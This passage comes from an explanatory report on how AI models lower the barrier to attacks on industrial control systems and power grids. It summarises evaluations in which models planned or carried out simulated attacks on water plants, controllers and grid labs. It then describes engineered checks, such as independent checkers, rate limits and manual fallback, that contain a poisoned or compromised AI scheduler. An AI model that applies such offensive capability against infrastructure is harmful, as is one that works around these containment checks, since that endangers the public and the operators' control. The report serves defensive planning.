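| AISI, models up to February 2026 | Simulated network | Complete a seven-step industrial attack | The newest models averaged fewer than two steps |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Working model of a water plant | Reconstruct an attack with prepared tools | Three hours instead of several weeks |
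| Forescout | Two models of controller in a laboratory | Adapt an existing attack from one to the other | 8.5 hours and $536, with a lot of expert help |
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | Isolated industrial laboratory | Eight attack scenarios | Met every objective |
| Frenos, October 2026 | Information about possible targets | Write a complete attack plan | 5.2% to about 90% success, depending on the model |

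*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models released over eighteen months on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing available to a model by the same factor, its performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money could therefore get further with the same model. For the newest models, the industrial system was much harder to attack than the company network.

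Eight months later, by contrast, AI models met every objective in a private test of eight scenarios set by the consultancy Booz Allen, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. In one scenario, they went from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment and worked around obstacles. Models have improved quickly, but the laboratory may also have been easier to attack than AISI's simulation. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results.

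In the US national laboratory's test, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude ready-made tools and had it imitate attacks on a model water plant so that defenders could practise against them. The time saving of several weeks that Anthropic reported is the laboratory's own estimate. It applies to reconstructing an attack with expert preparation, which is easier than inventing one.

Forescout's researchers used AI to adapt an attack from one WAGO controller to another, but ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* says people still had to steer the AI past dead ends and false leads. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) identifies the model as Claude. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant needed no such exploit, because they got into a WAGO controller with its default password.

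### The Frenos planning test

Frenos, which sells security products for industrial systems, tested ten AI models on almost 17,000 tasks, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan from information about a target. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American one 5.2%.

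If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, too many for chance to explain gaps this large. But Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the lower-scoring ones lacked ability or refused to help. The company used fairly simple software to guide the models, and co-founder Harry Thomas said better software might have raised the scores.

Carrying out an attack also takes more than a complete plan. The test didn't require the models to break into anything, deal with a changed password or make a machine move. A plan that looks right can fail because of a single undocumented device. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers failed to connect to some motor drives, most likely because they had mapped the network incompletely.

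### How far AI lowers the barrier

Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say that AI is dramatically lowering the barrier to industrial attacks. The effort of learning about specialised equipment used to deter many hackers. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) takes the opposing view that the main obstacle is knowledge of the physical process. It also describes attacks on US controllers since March 2026, including some in the energy sector, in which a suspected Iranian group used the manufacturer's legitimate configuration software and needed no exploit.

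The first view is more convincing about attack preparation. Both the tests and the US advisory indicate that AI cuts the time and skill needed to write code and understand devices. Downloadable models are also catching up with the frontier. In a separate study, AISI found that one trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, while those released in the first nine months of 2025 trailed by six to ten months. If the same gap applied to Frenos's test, a downloadable model could match the October 2026 leaders between February and May 2027. Its developer couldn't stop attackers from using it once they had downloaded it.

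Access is a weaker barrier than the second view suggests. Attackers in Poland got in through default passwords and gateways without a second login check, and AI can search for such mistakes at many sites at once. Site knowledge is a better barrier, because no public manual explains which pump at a particular plant matters most, so attackers have to find that out from inside. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* cites Dragos's finding that several state-aligned groups began in 2025 to collect configuration and alarm files for this purpose. AI can read stolen files quickly, so this barrier is probably weakening too.

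Faster attacks also give defenders less time to notice an intruder. The attackers began scanning the Polish mobile network on 18 December, 11 days before the damage. If a plant's monitoring had a 10% chance of detecting an intruder each day, the chance of detection over 11 days would be 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69%. If AI compressed the same work into one day, the chance would be 10%. But an AI agent that sends thousands of commands might be easier to spot, which would offset some of the advantage of its speed.

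Causing physical effects remains the hardest part of an attack. The attackers in Ukraine spent months preparing for outages that lasted hours, and the one known attempt to disable relays as part of a blackout failed. Even if the attack on 30 Polish wind and solar farms had completely succeeded, it wouldn't have destabilised the grid. A better plan doesn't change a grid's inertia, the size of its reserves or whether staff can close a breaker by hand. AI could help attackers hit many more sites at once or choose a moment when the grid is weak, but they would still need to control a very large amount of power or a well-chosen part of the network.

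In the insurer's formula, AI mainly raises the number of attempts and the chance of success. If attempts rose from one every 20 years to one every two, and the chance of success rose from 1% to 5%, the expected loss would increase 50-fold, from $136 million to $6.8 billion a year. This assumes the chance that a successful attack causes a collapse stays at 50%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate how AI can greatly increase the risk without making any single blackout easy to cause. The most likely early result is more small incidents at plants and shops with exposed controllers, where an attacker can do damage through a single machine without setting off a cascade.

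## Limiting the damage a compromised component can do

Some tampered chips and poisoned models will pass every check that a utility can afford. Engineers can still limit the harm by designing the grid so that no single device, model or account can move much power quickly. These limits work even if no one finds the backdoor or knows who planted it.

### Controls that work on undiscovered faults

| Control | What it limits | How it can fail |
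| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed physical limits, such as a fuse or a small power converter | The power one site can supply or draw | Many sites act together |
| Independent protection, such as a relay | Damage to one piece of equipment | The relay shares a chip or network with the equipment it protects |
| Separated networks | How far an intruder can move | Someone adds a remote connection |
| Several suppliers | The capacity that one flaw can affect | Their products contain the same part |
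| Staggered commands | How fast many devices can change | The attacker can remove the delay |
| Manual operation | Dependence on computers | Too few staff know how to do it |

Separating networks is easiest when an AI system only gives advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. This works for a demand forecast that staff read on a screen. Software that commands batteries needs a connection back in, so the commands themselves must be limited.

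Using several suppliers helps if each one's share is smaller than the grid's reserves. Suppose inverters are supplying 6 GW to a grid that can withstand a sudden loss of 3 GW. Compromising a maker with 60% of the market could remove 3.6 GW, while compromising one of three equal makers could remove 2 GW. But if two of those three use the same wireless chip, a flaw in it could affect 4 GW.

Staggering commands gives operators time to respond. If 400,000 household inverters each wait a random time of up to ten minutes before acting on a stop command, the grid loses about 200 MW a minute instead of 2 GW in a second. A separate component has to enforce the wait, because a malicious firmware update could otherwise remove it. Makers can also send each update to 1% of inverters (20 MW) first and watch them for a few days. That would catch an update that causes immediate failures, but not one set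 to trigger on a date months later.

### A battery and its checker

Suppose a town draws up to 60 MW, and the line that supplies it can carry 120 MW. At the evening peak, a 100 MW battery beside the town supplies 40 MW, so the line carries only 20 MW. An AI scheduler relying on a false price forecast then commands the battery to start charging at 100 MW within a second.

A separate controller, the checker, receives the command before the battery does. Its two fixed rules limit charging to 50 MW and any change in output to 10 MW per minute.

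| | Scheduler's request | What the checker allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | From supplying 40 MW to drawing 100 MW | From supplying 40 MW to drawing 50 MW |
| Time taken | 1 second | 9 minutes |
| Final flow on the line | 160 MW | 110 MW |
| Result | The line overloads, its relay disconnects it, and the town loses power | The line stays within its limit |

The checker works the same way whether the cause was a poisoned model, a tampered chip or a stolen password. It should also alert staff whenever it blocks a request, which gives them nine minutes to find out why the battery is charging at the evening peak. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory describes engineered controls of this kind as acting "directly at the physical and algorithmic levels".

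The speed limit would stop the battery from correcting the grid's frequency within a second, which is one of its most useful jobs. Engineers could add an exception that allows a fast change only when the checker's own meter shows it would bring the frequency closer to normal. A false forecast couldn't trigger the exception, but someone who tampered with that meter could.

The checker must therefore be independent of the scheduler. It needs its own measurements and should preferably come from a different manufacturer, and staff should be able to change its limits only on site. The attackers in Poland disabled some protection relays, and a checker on the same network with the same default password would have offered little protection. The checker should also be simple, because engineers can test two fixed rules far more thoroughly than a neural network.

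### When permitted actions add up

Suppose 40 identical batteries, each beside a town like this one, receive the same bad instruction. The 50 Hz grid has 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and 2,000 MW of reserves.

| | No checkers | A checker on each battery | A shared limit as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total change | 5,600 MW | 3,600 MW | 3,600 MW |
| Time taken | 1 second | 9 minutes | 36 minutes |
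| Time until the change exceeds reserves | Under half a second | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Without checkers, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in about two seconds if nothing else intervened, too fast for anyone to stop. The checkers keep every battery within its own rules and prevent local lines from overloading. The total change still exceeds the grid's reserves, but operators might be able to stop the emergency.

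The last column adds a limit of 100 MW per minute for all 40 batteries together. If the company that runs the scheduler enforces this limit, an intruder in its systems could remove it, so the grid operator or another separate organisation should enforce it instead. Engineers could also fix each battery's limit at 2.5 MW per minute, which needs no communication between sites. However, a legitimate 90 MW change at one battery would take 36 minutes, even when the other 39 are idle.

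Limits on size and speed also fail to stop a bad plan that unfolds slowly. The false solar forecast in the poisoning example left a battery nearly empty at 6 pm without any abrupt change. Requiring the battery to hold a minimum charge by late afternoon would reduce the harm, but on most days the owner would have to buy energy that the town turned out not to need.

### Cyber-informed engineering and DerGuard

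Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory have developed this way of thinking into a method called cyber-informed engineering. Its twelve principles include simpler designs, layered defences and planned resilience (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* sets out questions for each phase of a system's life and is meant to complement ordinary security standards. 1898 & Co.'s *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber-Informed Engineering* describes a related method that starts by assuming a capable attacker will get in, then works on reducing the consequences.

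Idaho National Laboratory prefers to eliminate a hazard, substitute something safer or build in an engineered control. Written procedures cost less but are less effective. The toy battery's owner could eliminate the overload by installing a converter that can't draw more than 50 MW, or substitute a fixed daily timetable for the AI scheduler. The checker is an engineered control, and a rule that staff must approve large changes is a procedure. A backup generator at the town's hospital would protect patients without preventing the blackout.

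The laboratory drew the twelve principles from decades of assessing real systems. That experience is useful, but it doesn't measure how much harm the method prevents.

Georgia Tech's DerGuard project aims to protect distributed energy resources. The US Department of Energy gave it $4.2 million in early 2024. According to Georgia Tech's *Department of Energy Awards $4.2 Million to Guard Power Grid*, the researchers planned to first identify the sets of devices that would let an attacker cause the most trouble, based on factors such as size and location on the grid. They then planned to use AI tools to find and fix flaws in those devices. The team also planned a testbed with industry partners.

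Ranking devices makes sense because a utility can't examine them all. Ten batteries of 20 MW can move as much power as 40,000 household inverters, and are much easier to inspect. But the utility has to rank devices that share an update server as one set, or each household inverter will appear harmless. The ranking would also be valuable to an attacker.

Georgia Tech has announced DerGuard's aims but no test results, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works. Saman Zonouz, who leads the project, warns in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that AI security tools can give attackers new targets. He wants a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system fails. His warning applies to DerGuard too, because a tool that can automatically change the software in thousands of inverters has much the same reach as a manufacturer's update service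 and needs similar limits.

### What human approval can and can't do

A person can't approve a relay opening a breaker in a tenth of a second or a battery responding to a sudden fall in frequency, so engineers have to set limits on these actions beforehand. A nine-minute battery change leaves a person time for a quick check, and tomorrow's generator schedule leaves hours. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

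The number of decisions also limits how much people can review. If software sends 1,000 battery instructions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, the company needs more than eight people doing nothing else. Staff would do better to approve the checker's limits in advance and review only the requests it blocks.

Approval also adds little if the operator sees only the information that misled the AI. A false solar forecast will be consistent with the schedule based on it, but a meter at the solar farm or a phone call could reveal the error. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong.

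People tend to accept automated advice even when they have good information. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges during a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the test events. Those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed, although the gauges showed everything they needed. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they did so about two-thirds of the time.

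Trained control-room staff may do better than students, but FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Utilities could measure the problem by adding deliberate errors to training exercises, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. Requiring staff to justify every rejection, but never an approval, will probably make the bias worse.

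The 2025 principles say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

### Manual operation and restart

In both Ukrainian blackouts, staff restored power by closing breakers manually. CISA and its partners want operators to be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance what level of poor performance would trigger the switch. For a forecasting model, the fallback could be yesterday's demand adjusted for temperature. This would be less accurate, but a poisoned model couldn't affect it.

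After a total blackout, operators restart the grid from a few power stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric plants. They use these stations to energise nearby lines and start other stations, then reconnect customers in small blocks. The grid has little inertia while so few generators are running, so a restart plan should keep any inverters and batteries suspected of being compromised disconnected until more of the grid is running.

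The plan also needs clean copies of controller programs, settings and models, stored where an intruder can't reach them. Backups helped the smaller Polish plant recover quickly. Engineers should close the intruders' route in before they reconnect the equipment. If someone planted a backdoor long before the attack, the backups may contain it too. The plan should also include phones or radios with their own power supply, because voice systems failed during Spain's recovery.

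Idaho National Laboratory's *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026) recommends regular tests of backup systems and manual controls. These tests can show whether anyone on staff still knows how to operate a substation by hand after experienced operators retire.

### What the rules require

American grid-security rules are strict for large installations but mostly don't cover small ones. NERC's standards are mandatory, and a violation can cost up to $1 million a day. According to the same laboratory report, they generally cover transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts or more and power plants of at least 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW). They therefore cover an 80 MW power station but not 400,000 household inverters that together supply 2 GW and connect to one maker's server. A 2014 estimate put the standards' coverage at only 10–20% of the grid's physical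 assets.

| Rule | Scope | Main duties | Date | Important gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NERC supply chain (CIP-013) | Medium- and high-impact control systems on the main grid | Plan for supplier risks, check software | In force, with revisions due in 2027 | A hidden circuit could pass |
| NERC low-impact sites (CIP-003-11) | Less critical systems on the main grid | Verify remote users, protect login details, detect malicious traffic | Approved March 2026 | Explicit response duty only after a disruption |
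| NERC network monitoring (CIP-015) | Medium- and high-impact systems with outside connections | Monitor traffic inside the network | October 2028 to October 2031 | Low-impact systems |
| 2025 AI principles | Infrastructure companies using AI | Testing, human oversight, fallback | Published December 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU electricity network code | Companies important to cross-border power flows | Risk assessments, security controls | In force since June 2024, with phased duties | Most small devices |
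| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI safety components in electricity supply | Risk management, human oversight, robustness | 2 December 2027 | Probably many forecasting models |

The supply-chain standard requires utilities to plan for supplier risks, but not to open chips and inspect them. In September 2025, FERC (2025) ordered NERC to close gaps in the standard within 18 months of the order, or by March 2027. FERC's own summary counts from the order's effective date instead, which would give NERC until May 2027. NERC was still working on the revision in May 2026, according to Johnson's *2025-06 Project Update* (2026). The proposed revision would cover more equipment and make utilities reassess supplier risks more often (Fortress Information Security, *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*).

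Network monitoring should help utilities find intruders who have got past a firewall. It will become mandatory for control centres in October 2028 and for the last medium-impact sites in October 2031, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial networks it assessed, though it sells such monitoring and so has an interest in the result.

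FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of the 40 batteries. FERC approved the standard because a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites could do much more harm than an attack on one. Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder is of little use without a duty to respond. FERC declined to add one, noting that utilities must already have incident-response plans. The objection still has force. In 2023, hackers linked to a foreign state spent more than 300 days in a small US utility's network, until the FBI alerted the utility.

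NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that most operational technology now lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules. It recommends a second login check for all interactive remote access. It proposes only continued monitoring of the risk from car chargers and from companies that aggregate small batteries and solar panels.

States regulate most small devices, and their rules vary widely. By 2024, only seven states had fully adopted the 2018 version of IEEE 1547, which contains no cybersecurity requirements for distributed energy resources. A newer companion guide covers security but is voluntary. Certification isn't a good substitute for testing. Idaho National Laboratory cites tests in which inverters certified to industry standards failed nine of ten security test cases.

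The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024) sets cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows. The regulation defines both minimum and advanced requirements, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)* by APG, Austria's grid operator. Risk assessments every three years identify the companies whose digital processes matter most to those flows, according to Enlit. A company that controls many small batteries could qualify, but the owner of one battery almost certainly wouldn't.

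The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review; Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

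The AI Act's high-risk duties mention both data poisoning and over-reliance on automated output, but in electricity supply they apply to safety components. An AI system that protects equipment from dangerous conditions may qualify, while an ordinary demand forecast probably doesn't, even though it affects which generators run. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

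Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products that connect to a network, including small devices such as household inverters. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers, from December 2027, to design these products securely and fix their flaws. This should make break-ins harder, but it doesn't directly limit how much power one maker's server can switch at once.

### What the safeguards cost

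The new duties for low-impact sites look affordable. FERC estimates that the paperwork will cost each company $14,938 over three years, or about $25 million for all 1,673 companies. It also estimates one-time costs of about $19,000 for each of the 406 small companies.

Lost efficiency may cost more. Suppose the toy battery needs 200 MWh a night, and electricity costs €50 per MWh for two hours and €70 for the next two. Charging at 100 MW, the battery can buy it all at the lower price. At the checker's 50 MW limit, it must buy half at the higher price, which adds €2,000 a night, or €730,000 a year if it happens every night. The line could safely carry more at night, when the town draws only 20 MW. A limit that rose as the town's demand fell would avoid most of the extra cost, but the checker would then depend on a demand measurement that an attacker could falsify.

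Restrictions on suppliers can slow construction, as the dispute over Chinese inverters in Europe showed. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese manufacturers produce 70–90% of essential grid components, such as inverters, batteries and control systems. New US limits on tax credits for projects with Chinese parts arrived just as data centres began to push up electricity demand, and utilities lack good alternatives for many components. The advantage of containment is that a utility can add a checker to equipment it already owns while it waits for another supplier.

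Security equipment can also cause new faults. Attackers once exploited a flaw in a Utah power producer's firewall and repeatedly cut the company's contact with several generation sites for five minutes at a time. The Polish attackers also got in through firewall devices. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

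The battery checkers could fail in the same way. If all 40 came from one maker and a bad update made them stop their batteries at the evening peak, the grid would lose 1,600 MW at once. Buying checkers from two makers and updating them in stages would reduce that risk. Engineers also have to choose what a battery does when its checker fails. Stopping the battery protects the local line but removes power the grid may need, while holding its current output maintains supply but could eventually drain it.
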